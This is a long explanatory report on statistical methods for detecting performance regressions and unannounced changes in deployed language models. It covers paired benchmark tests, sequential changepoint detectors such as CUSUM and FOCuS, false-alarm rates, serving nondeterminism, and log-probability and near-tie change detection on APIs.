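The team tested versions of Meta's Llama models and other open models on up to six benchmarks, with 25,282 questions in total. The table shows four of the comparisons. The *cache* stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

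| Model and change | Newly failed | Newly solved | Change in accuracy | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

The two 8-bit versions of the 8B model changed almost the same number of results, but only the one with the 8-bit cache got worse. The number of changed results is therefore a poor measure of regression. Four changes that should have had no effect, including the plain rerun, altered between 1.3% and 2.8% of results, and the test flagged none of them.

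The paper claims that its tests can confidently attribute a loss of 0.3% to real degradation, based on the 70B model's loss of 0.29 points. That comparison covered 20,282 questions, after the team excluded a mathematics benchmark on which a parsing problem kept scores near zero. The paired test gave a z of 2.0, whereas an unpaired test would have given only 0.6.

The paper combines benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up all the changed results as if they came from one large benchmark, which works best when a change affects every benchmark similarly. The "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a fall and uses simulation to correct for having picked the worst one. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values, and in simulations it was a compromise between the other two.

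One 8-bit version of the 8B model shows why the choice of test matters. It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it newly failed 17 and newly solved only 4, and the max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014.

For the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05. They acknowledge that this rule could in principle produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was lower. A strict correction for three tests would raise the smallest p-value to 0.075, so "confidently" is too strong here. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss on the 8B model is far stronger.

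Their formula for power supports the same reading. A pooled test on another 20,282 questions would detect a true loss of 0.29 points only about 64% of the time. Detecting a loss of 0.3 points 80% of the time would take about 29,000 questions, assuming results changed at the same rate.

The method can also expose software faults. A 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 17.7% instead of 57.15%, but its score fell much less when the team spot-checked it with different software. They concluded that the program serving the model probably had a bug.

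### How many tasks a paired test needs

The number of tasks needed to detect a fall is 2.80² times the variance of the difference between the two versions' results on a single task, divided by the square of the fall. When few results change, this variance is close to the share of tasks whose result changes. In the 1,000-task example, the paired test needs only about an eighth as many tasks as an unpaired test because the two versions give the same result on 94% of tasks.

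Different models agree less often, so pairing helps less. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that Miller's unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect reliably with the leaderboard's questions. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were also too small to detect reliably. The count rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

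Kotawala also warns that some common sample-size calculators report the number of tasks for an unpaired test in a form that users can't simply multiply by one minus the correlation between the models' results. For pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, that multiplication gives 515 tasks, but the correct number is 1,028.

Leaving out tasks whose result never changes doesn't reduce power. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some added randomness and removed the questions it always or never solved. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the changed results for a 4-bit model and 89% for an 8-bit cache. The remaining questions no longer measure overall accuracy, and they may miss a regression on tasks the model used to solve every time.

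### Repeated answers to the same task

Pairing cancels differences in difficulty between tasks, but not the randomness in a model's answers, which Wang finds is usually the larger part of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

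Repeated answers to the same task do not count as extra tasks. If a model gave identical answers every time, ten runs would contain no more information than one, but a test that treated them as separate tasks would overstate the evidence. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the scores for each task before comparing the two versions. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeatedly swap the two versions' results on randomly chosen tasks.

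They used this approach on OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, with 24 runs per question. Neither rerunning the model nor using an 8-bit cache changed its score significantly. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000 lowered its score by 7 points, which the test detected easily.

Averaging is particularly important for agents, whose results can vary widely between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run, so an apparent loss of two or three points may be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which studies the software that connects a coding model to its tools, reports each difference beside the variation between reruns and the smallest difference detectable with its tasks.

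## How should a monitor raise alarms as scores arrive?

A paired comparison of two versions works only if the team knows that something changed and still has the old version. To catch an unannounced change, a monitor has to decide after every new score whether to raise an alarm. Rerunning a retrospective test each day would let false alarms accumulate, because a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk every time it is run.

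### Repeating a test every day

If the daily tests are independent, a 5% test gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one in a month is 79%. This chance grows more slowly when tests reuse earlier scores, because the tests overlap. If each day's test compares the average of all scores so far with a known level, and the noise is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. With a fixed limit, it approaches 100% as testing continues.

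*Who Drifted* measured how often a test at the 5% level raises false alarms when it compares a moving window of scores with a baseline after every observation. On two datasets, the test raised an alarm in 75% and 67% of the series in which nothing had changed. When there was a real change, the test raised an alarm before it in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records. Each day's batch was a random sample of the same data, so every alarm was false. One of the five detectors, the population stability index, sorts records into ten bins and compares the bin counts with those of a reference set. It raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on 12 days when they had 150, and on fewer than two days when they had 200.

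The usual alarm limit for this index is 0.2, whatever the batch size. With ten bins and n records, sampling noise alone raises the index to about 9/n on average, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. A fixed limit therefore produces more false alarms in small batches.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the features being tested, substantially reduced false alarms. But the study's tables list identical counts with and without the correction, for all three detectors that used it and at every batch size.

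### Average run length and detection delay

A false-alarm rate per test is not very informative for a monitor that never stops testing, so false alarms are usually measured by the *average run length*, the mean time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time from a real change to the alarm. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for monitoring deployed models with these measures, and defines the alarm time as the first moment a detection statistic exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold increases both the average run length and the detection delay.

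A monitor with an average run length of one year has about an 8% chance of raising at least one false alarm in any month and a 63% chance in any year, because false alarms arrive at nearly random times.

A rule that uses only the latest score has a poor trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. To limit false alarms to one a year, the hypothetical monitor would have to raise an alarm only at scores of about 38% or lower, which occur about once in 37 days after a six-point fall.

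The number of false alarms a team can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, studied systems that retrain a model after every alarm. On a dataset of airline flights, a standard detector raised 36 alarms and the model averaged 48.6% accuracy. Their method, which tests whether retraining helped after each alarm and adjusts the threshold based on the result, raised three alarms and the model averaged 58.3% accuracy.

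### Page's CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better rule in 1954. It adds up evidence of a change over many scores and resets to zero whenever the total favors no change.

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall from 58% to 52%, and let d be the number of points by which today's score falls short of 58. The squared distance from the old level is d², and from the new level it is (d − 6)². The first minus the second is 12(d − 3), so a score counts as evidence for the fall when it is more than three points below 58. Page's rule adds up these amounts, without the constant 12:

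Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + d − 3)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The *tolerance*, 3, is half the fall the team wants to detect.

For the twenty invented scores, S is zero on day 10. The scores on days 11 to 15 are 48, 56, 60, 50 and 44, and they take S to 7, 6, 1, 6 and 17. By day 20, S has reached 30. With h at 14, the alarm would have come on day 15. With h at 32, there would be no alarm by day 20, but a score of 52 or lower on day 21 would trigger one.

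The table shows approximate results for the hypothetical monitor if the level doesn't drift and the errors are independent.

| Threshold h | Average run length | Delay, 12-point fall | Delay, 6-point fall | Delay, 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 month | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 32 | 1 year | 4 days | 11 days | 33 days |
| 51 | 10 years | 6 days | 17 days | 71 days |

Cutting false alarms from one a year to one every ten years adds only six days to the delay in detecting a six-point fall. As the threshold rises, the delay for falls larger than the tolerance grows roughly in proportion, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. A three-point fall only cancels the tolerance, so the alarm doesn't sound until noise happens to lower the scores enough to trigger it.

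### The Page–Hinkley test

Page's rule requires a known normal level. The Page–Hinkley test instead uses the average of all scores since the last reset. Each day it subtracts the new score and the tolerance from that average, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest point so far by more than a threshold. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as restarting from zero in Page's rule.

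The average includes the new scores, so it gradually falls with the level. A fall soon after a reset therefore becomes harder to detect each day, and a slow decline may never produce enough evidence for an alarm.

The threshold still has to suit the data. *What Changed?* (2026) compared detectors on artificial data streams and found that Page–Hinkley could avoid all false alarms only with a threshold so high that it missed every real change in one test set.

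### FOCuS

The team has to tune both rules in advance to one size of fall. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) introduced FOCuS, an algorithm that tests for every size at once.

When the normal level is known, the evidence that the level changed just before a given day is the square of the total shortfall from that day onward, divided by the product of the number of days and the noise variance. On day 20 of the invented series, the shortfalls from day 11 onward total 60 points, so the evidence for a six-point fall after day 10 is 60²/(10 × 49), or 7.35. The shortfalls from day 14 onward total 50 points over seven days, so the evidence for a seven-point fall after day 13 is 50²/(7 × 49), or 7.29.

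Checking every possible starting day would take longer each day. FOCuS uses functional pruning, as FPOP and DeCAFS do, and keeps one parabola for each starting day that could still prove best. Fan and colleagues note that the number of parabolas grows on average only with the logarithm of the series length, so FOCuS gets the exact answer with little computation. It can also treat the normal level as unknown, which worked substantially better in simulations with many data streams than estimating each level from 500 earlier points and treating the estimate as exact.

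### When errors carry over

All these run lengths assume independent errors. If half of each error carries over to the next day, the variance of long averages triples, and Page's rule with a threshold of 32 gives a false alarm every two or three months instead of every year.

One fix is to raise the threshold to about 65, which restores a run length of one year. The delay in detecting a six-point fall then grows from 11 days to more than three weeks.

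Another repair is to monitor prediction errors. The team predicts each day's deviation from the normal level as φ times the previous day's, then applies Page's rule to the errors. These are independent from day to day if φ is right. With φ at 0.5, a lasting six-point fall in the score shows up in the errors as six points on the first day and three points on each day after. The delay is again about three weeks, so most of the slowdown comes from the noise itself rather than the choice of repair.

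Detection is much slower when noise is persistent. If φ is 0.9, the same fall shrinks to 0.6 points in the prediction errors, which have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Page's rule, tuned to a fall of that size and to one false alarm a year, takes about ten weeks to detect it.

Most of the evidence of a shift comes on its first day, and Page's rule hardly uses it. A rule that raises an alarm whenever one prediction error is more than 2.8 standard deviations below zero also gives about one false alarm a year. It catches a 12-point fall on the first day 88% of the time, but a six-point fall only 21% of the time. Fan and colleagues' version of FOCuS for autocorrelated noise avoids the choice between the two rules by giving the first scores after a possible change their full weight.

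They set the threshold by simulating many series with the estimated noise and no abrupt shift, then picking the value that gives the desired false-alarm rate. They find that thresholds from formulas tend to be stricter than necessary.

Simulated series are only as realistic as their noise model. Replaying real scores from a quiet period avoids this problem, as it does for the DeCAFS penalty, but requires a long history. Pooling the histories of many unchanged models helps, unless a shared fault in the test moves all their scores together.

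### Tests that stay valid however long they run

Some newer methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. In *What Changed?*, such a test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. The protection is worth the delay, but it is usually guaranteed only if the order of the scores carries no information, which is not true of autocorrelated scores.

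Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested one of these monitors on the errors of forecasting models. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the requirement, but in all 135 runs on real data.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested a detector calibrated for dependence in a similar forecasting set-up. The detector raised an alarm in 144 of 180 runs, after a median of 5,076 steps. The same detector calibrated for independent data raised one in all 180 runs, after a median of 167 steps. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real electricity, traffic and weather data change over time. But the thirtyfold difference in timing suggests that dependence caused most of the early alarms.

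### Is there an online DeCAFS?

FOCuS and the version by Fan and colleagues both assume a constant level until the change, so on a drifting series they will eventually raise an alarm for drift alone. The hypothetical monitor's level typically moves five points in 100 days, enough to set off Page's rule with a fixed baseline of 58.

There appears to be no published online version of DeCAFS with a known average run length. DeCAFS processes scores in order, so a team could extend its cost curve by one day each evening. However, its default penalty of 2 log n is meant for a single analysis of a finished series, so the team would have to set the penalty by simulation or by replaying past scores.

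A simpler substitute is to track the drifting level with an exponentially weighted average and apply Page's rule to the prediction errors. With the best weights for the hypothetical monitor, the average moves 6.9% of the way toward each new score. It therefore follows a sudden fall just as it follows drift, covering half of the fall in ten days.

This limits how much waiting can help. For one false alarm a year, Page's rule with a tolerance of three points needs a threshold of about 34. A 12-point fall pushes the sum past that threshold by about the fifth day. A six-point fall adds only about 14 points on average before the remaining gap is smaller than the tolerance, and then the sum tends to shrink. If the monitor doesn't catch the fall within a few weeks, it will probably never catch it.

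### Watching many series

False alarms also add up across series. A team that watches 25 models, each with an average run length of one year, gets a false alarm about every two weeks.

Software companies have dealt with this on a far larger scale. Meta's FBDetect, which its engineers described in 2024, looks for code changes that make the company's services slower or more expensive to run. It monitors about 800,000 series, so testing each one separately every day at the 5% level would give about 40,000 false alarms a day. FBDetect therefore treats a detected changepoint only as a candidate. It discards shifts that soon disappear, filters out apparent regressions caused by work moving from one part of a program to another, and merges alerts that have the same cause.

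Meta's FBDetect can find regressions as small as 0.005%, partly because it measures individual subroutines. A slowdown too small to detect in a server's total load can be a large change in one subroutine. An AI team could similarly track groups of related tasks, but the score for a group of ten tasks is much noisier than the score for the whole test, whereas Meta can collect samples from millions of servers.

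### AI Stupid Level

AI Stupid Level, a company that monitors commercial language models, publishes most details of its alarm system. According to the company's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, every model attempts seven coding tasks every four hours and one set each of reasoning and tool-use tests every day. A separate Page–Hinkley detector tracks the daily median score on each of the three suites.

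The tolerance is one point on a 100-point scale. The threshold is 30 points for coding and reasoning. Tool-use scores are noisier, so their threshold is 50, and the total must stay above it for three daily runs in a row. A detector needs ten daily results before it can raise an alarm, and it restarts whenever the tests change. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that on 8 November 2026 all 75 detectors, three for each of 25 models, were active and none had raised an alarm.

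The company tested the 30-point rule by adding falls of known size to simulated scores. The table gives the share of falls detected within 30 days, with the median delay in parentheses.

| Day-to-day noise | 3-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% (18 days) | 100% (8 days) | 100% (3 days) | none in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7 days) | 100% (3 days) | one per 4,400 days |
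| 5 points | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5 days) | 99% (2 days) | one per 180 days |

The rule should produce these delays, because a five-point fall adds four points a day after subtracting the tolerance and so takes seven or eight days to reach 30. The shorter delays in the bottom row are partly due to chance, because a detector that averages one false alarm every 180 days will raise one in about 15% of 30-day periods.

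In September 2026, the median model's day-to-day noise was 2.0 points on reasoning and 3.9 on tool use. The company estimates that the 30-point rule would raise about two false tool-use alarms a month across all models. The stricter rule raises one every three or four months but detects a three-point fall within 30 days less than half the time.

The published results vary the amount of noise but not its autocorrelation. If the noise were 5 points and half of each error carried over, the average run length would fall from 180 days to roughly two months. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) warns against treating daily scores as independent. In an analysis of 31,352 hourly results, scores varied by 2.8 points within a day, while the daily medians varied by 8.4. If the hourly errors were independent, the medians should vary much less than the individual scores. Real changes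 in the models or tests may explain part of the difference.

The same document reports the false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the tests in real use. Over 1,332 model-days, the tests raised seven alerts that nothing else corroborated, about one per 190 model-days. With so few alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 90 model-days to one per 470. Some of the seven alerts may also have been real regressions. The company confirmed no regressions in that period, so these results can't be used to estimate how many real ones the tests would catch.

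A second alarm detects sudden collapses. Every hour, each model answers two fixed coding problems twice. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, then compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours each with the week before. The alarm goes off only if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. For 25 models that is 1,200 tests a day, of which about 12 would have a p-value below 0.01 by chance alone, so the minimum fall matters for limiting false alarms. In a replay of past data, the company inserted 22 falls from 100 to 50, and the alarm caught them all with a median delay of four hours. Falls of 50 points are easy to detect, so this result is little evidence of how well the alarm would catch falls of 12 or 15 points.

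The size and significance conditions date from 13 September 2026. Before then, any 10% fall in the 24-hour average triggered this alarm, and the answers were cut off at 500 tokens. AI Stupid Level has since retracted all 446 incidents that the old rule produced, along with 46 provider-wide incidents that came from mixing scores on different scales.

AI Stupid Level also has a commercial interest in detecting changes. The company's *An independent watchdog for AI model performance* says it takes no money from model providers, but it sells subscriptions and data. Its main product is a router that sends each customer's request to the model that currently scores best. The router ranks models with an open alarm below the others, so a false alarm can divert paying customers' requests from a model that hasn't changed.

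## What does the noise in deployed language models look like?

How often a monitor raises false alarms depends on how much its scores vary, how long errors persist and how fast the level drifts. Few researchers have measured any of these for deployed language models. Long records are rare, partly because they cost money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues have kept their tests cheap enough to run daily, but the tests run at 2 a.m., so they can't show how scores change during the day.

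### Three months of one physics question

In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for variation within the day by asking GPT-4o the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, is about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. They used one dated snapshot of the model, the same prompt throughout and a temperature of 1, at which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Each of the four answer options was worth 0.25 points, so random guessing would average 0.5.

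The mean score over 6,930 answers was 0.632. A straight line fitted to the scores changed by 0.014 over the whole period, which was not significant, though the data are also compatible with a change of up to about 0.04.

Tschisgale and Wulff looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths. Six waves were stronger than in 95% of randomly shuffled copies of the series. Their periods were 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By their calculation, these waves make up 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages. Each wave alone moves the score by about 0.015 in either direction. Added together, the waves swing by 0.139 between their highest and lowest points over a long period, which includes the rare times when they line up.

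### How much of this is sampling noise?

The study's own figures suggest that the rhythm is much weaker, if it exists at all. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the average of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082, even if the model never changes. The observed value was 0.083.

A real rhythm as strong as the reported one would have raised the standard deviation to about 0.090. With almost 700 time points, chance typically moves the standard deviation by only about 0.002, so a rhythm that strong is unlikely. Real changes in the level account for an estimated 2% of the variance, and the most that fits the data is about 15%. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute 80% of the variance to sampling noise, but sampling noise can explain nearly all of it.

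The significance test has the same problem as searching a series for its best changepoint. It checks 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so four or five should pass by chance. Six passed, and pure noise would produce at least that many roughly a quarter of the time. The calculation then counts all the power at those frequencies as periodic, including the noise that helped them pass. In a series of pure noise, it would count about 15% of the variance as periodic on average.

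The periods are not convincing either. A daily rhythm should produce a 24-hour wave, but there was none. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that the strength of the daily rhythm varies over the week, which would replace the 24-hour wave with waves of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour wave matches an observed one, but the closest observed wave to 28 hours is 30.9 hours. They similarly explain the 9.6-hour wave as a by-product of a 12-hour wave, which they say should produce waves of 10.6 and 9.2 hours. The correct values are 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the explanation fails.

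In its general form, their hypothesis allows a wave at any whole number of cycles per week. Those frequencies are so close together relative to the resolution of the analysis that almost any peak would be near one.

The study appears to have no published replication or reply. It covers only one question and one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced as its flagship. A weak rhythm may still exist, and other models or tasks may have stronger ones, but these data are poor evidence for a swing of 14% of the scale.

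### Why the same request gets different answers

In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs for the same request about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, while a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time.

The main cause is that servers process many users' requests together, in *batches*. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives zero, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The programs that add them split the lists differently for different batch sizes, so a request's results depend slightly on how many other requests are in its batch.

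These differences are usually too small to matter. But if the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward may differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences between a model's answers to the same prompt mainly to changes in batch size. In the lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with ordinary software, but only one when the software did the arithmetic in the same order for every batch size. Many people had blamed the parallel calculations on graphics chips, but the paper rejects this as the main explanation because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

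Providers could remove this variation, but doing so slows their servers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output cut the speed of a batch of 11 by more than half, because all the other requests had to use the slower programs too. Variation also arises when servers reuse stored intermediate results for text they have already processed, because this changes how many tokens the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of this effect in which every request was sent alone to rule out batching.

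For a monitor, most of this is ordinary noise. The batch changes constantly while a model is answering, so there is little reason to expect one day's rounding errors to resemble the next day's. At temperatures above zero, the random choice of tokens usually adds more noise than rounding does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding noticeably affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. It concludes that rounding is unlikely to explain differences between models' benchmark scores.

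A change in the serving software affects every request from then on. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which switching that software alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, which a monitor would record as a jump.

### Could busy servers make a model worse?

Server load follows daily and weekly cycles, and batch sizes vary with it. Answers could vary on the same cycles, but rounding differences should correct about as many answers as they spoil. In the reruns by Kübler and colleagues, for instance, nearly as many questions were newly failed as newly solved. A drop in the average score at busy times would have to come from some other change.

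Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a quantized model. They note that scores were generally higher from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. German time, which overlaps with the night in North America, when demand should be lower. The best time slot was Wednesday at 9 a.m. and the worst was Tuesday at 3 a.m.

However, they had no data on server load, and they call this explanation speculative. The snapshot may also have run on its own servers, separate from OpenAI's busier models. Their schedule has 56 combinations of weekday and time, with only about 120 answers each, so chance alone would make the best and worst combinations differ by about 0.11.

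In a smaller test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but the results stayed about the same. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect. Tschisgale and Wulff propose a better test that compares a hosted model with a copy on a private machine. If load causes the rhythm, the private copy should not show it.

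### Why a rhythm is neither AR(1) noise nor drift

If a monitor's scores follow a daily cycle, DeCAFS has no suitable term for it. The correlation between scores fades steadily with the time between them in AR(1) noise, whereas in a daily cycle it is negative at half a day and positive again at a full day. The table compares a pure daily cycle with AR(1) noise that has the same correlation between scores three hours apart.

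| Time between scores | Correlation, daily cycle | Correlation, AR(1) noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 hours | −1 | 0.25 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.06 |
| 48 hours | 1 | 0.004 |

A random walk doesn't fit a daily cycle either, because it tends to move further from its starting point over time, while the cycle returns to its starting point every 24 hours. Treating a cycle as one or the other can cause false changepoints, as Romano and colleagues showed in simulations with regular waves.

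Treating a daily cycle as AR(1) noise can also make a test too cautious. With the correlation in the table, AR(1) noise would make the variance of a long average almost six times as large as with independent errors. But a daily cycle adds nothing to an average over whole days, because the high and low hours cancel out.

Averaging eight evenly spaced scores a day removes a 24-hour wave, and averaging over whole weeks also removes a weekly wave and any other wave that completes a whole number of cycles in a week. A retrospective test loses almost nothing by using whole weeks, because the best window for the hypothetical monitor was 24 days on each side of a date, and windows of 21 or 28 days are nearly as good. A live monitor would lose more by waiting for a full week of scores, so it could instead compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

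Testing at the same time every day also keeps any daily rhythm from affecting the day-to-day changes, although the measured average may then be too high or too low. The schedule has to stay fixed, because moving the test from morning to night would make any daily rhythm appear as a jump.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting at least ten answers every hour for a week, or 1,680 in total. For their question, that would reduce the standard error to about 0.006. A team interested in general ability would do better to spread the same number of runs over many questions.

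### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A monitor can check the probabilities from which the model picks its next token instead of scoring its answers. About 23% of the working access points, or *endpoints*, on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return these probabilities on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They send this request repeatedly, average each token's log probability, and repeat the process at another time. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

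To see how sensitive this is, the team made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their parameters or adding random noise. They measured how often each test gave an altered model a higher value than an unaltered one. A useless test would do so 50% of the time. The log probability test did so 91.5% of the time, and a test that scored answers to 100 algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but at the prices the team used, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

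The team then applied the test to the hourly results from 189 real endpoints run by ten providers. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 results with the 24 before them. They reported a change if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

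Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed. The threshold of twelve standard deviations doesn't translate into a false-alarm rate, because successive values of the statistic share almost all their data and the team estimated the standard deviation from only 100 hourly values. Each value uses 48 hours of data, so those 100 values amount to about two independent comparisons.

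The other condition may matter more. A statistic of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In the laboratory, the method often detected a single step of fine-tuning, but a change that small might not meet this condition on a real endpoint. The rule also can't detect slow drift, because it compares each day only with the day before.

In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text. The method can show when to run a more expensive test, but not whether the model got worse.

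### Using near-ties to detect changes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper from a team that includes Chauvin, describes a way to detect model changes without access to token probabilities. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, rounding and batching determine which of the tied tokens the model outputs, so the answer varies. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the model outputs the same token every time.

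To find border inputs, the team sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. For monitoring, they record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, later collect three new answers to each, and compare the answer frequencies.

Three answers per prompt is a small sample, so the results are noisy. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be identical a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over five prompts reduces this noise. In laboratory tests, the method gave an altered model a higher value than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly monitoring costs $2.20 a year.

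The team also checked 53 real endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with a completely different one, which is stronger evidence than there is for any of the 37 earlier detections. The other seven changes are unconfirmed, though a similar replacement may explain two of them.

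Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change their models more often.

The method depends on the same variation that makes ordinary monitoring harder. If a provider switched to software that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the ties would stop varying and the test would report a change, even if the model was just as good as before.

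### Two studies of the same GPT-4o snapshot

Chauvin and colleagues monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff used, from June to December 2025, a period that includes all three months of the physics study. They detected no change. This doesn't contradict the reported rhythm, because their detection rule could hardly have detected a rhythm.

Each side of their comparison covers 24 hourly results, or one day, so a 24-hour wave averages to zero on both sides, however strong it is. Only about a tenth of a 21-hour wave's height remains after averaging. Averaging removes little of a weekly wave, since Monday's average can differ from Tuesday's, but the wave would have to be very large to meet the rule's two conditions.

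The studies also measured different things. One tracked the probabilities of the first token after the letter "x", and the other tracked whether a long solution to a physics problem ended in the right answer. A provider that limited the length of answers at busy times might lower the physics score without affecting the first token, but sending requests to a quantized model should affect both. Averaging the log probabilities separately for each hour of the day would therefore be a good test of the quantization explanation, but Chauvin and colleagues don't report this analysis.

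The simplest explanation is that the snapshot didn't change noticeably and most of the apparent rhythm is sampling noise. The log-probability data support the first claim only for large, lasting changes. The team found no such changes in any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. At 95% confidence, that is still compatible with one detectable change per endpoint every two to three years.

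### Has anyone fitted AR(1) noise and drift to model scores?

No published study appears to fit AR(1) noise and random-walk drift together to a language model's scores. Xie lists possible sources of drift in deployed models, including users' prompts, the search system, the tools and the rules for refusing requests, but doesn't estimate how much drift each one causes.

The closest work may be *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), which found that performance changes continuously over time on a range of benchmarks. Forecasts based on past scores predicted future performance better than the past scores themselves did. The paper links the changes in performance to shifts in what people write on the web, which change the text that models have to handle. This supports allowing for drift when a monitor uses fresh tasks, but it is little evidence about a monitor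 that reuses the same ones.

The GPT-4o series would be a good place to start, because Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data. Nearly all its variance matches independent sampling noise, so the estimate of φ should be close to zero. Drift is harder to rule out. The hypothetical monitor's drift of 0.5 points a day would give the level a standard deviation of about 1.9 points over three months. The best estimate of this standard deviation from the GPT-4o data is 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, but anything up to about 3 points is plausible.

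AI Stupid Level's daily medians vary more than independent hourly errors would explain, which is a reason not to assume that every monitor has independent noise.

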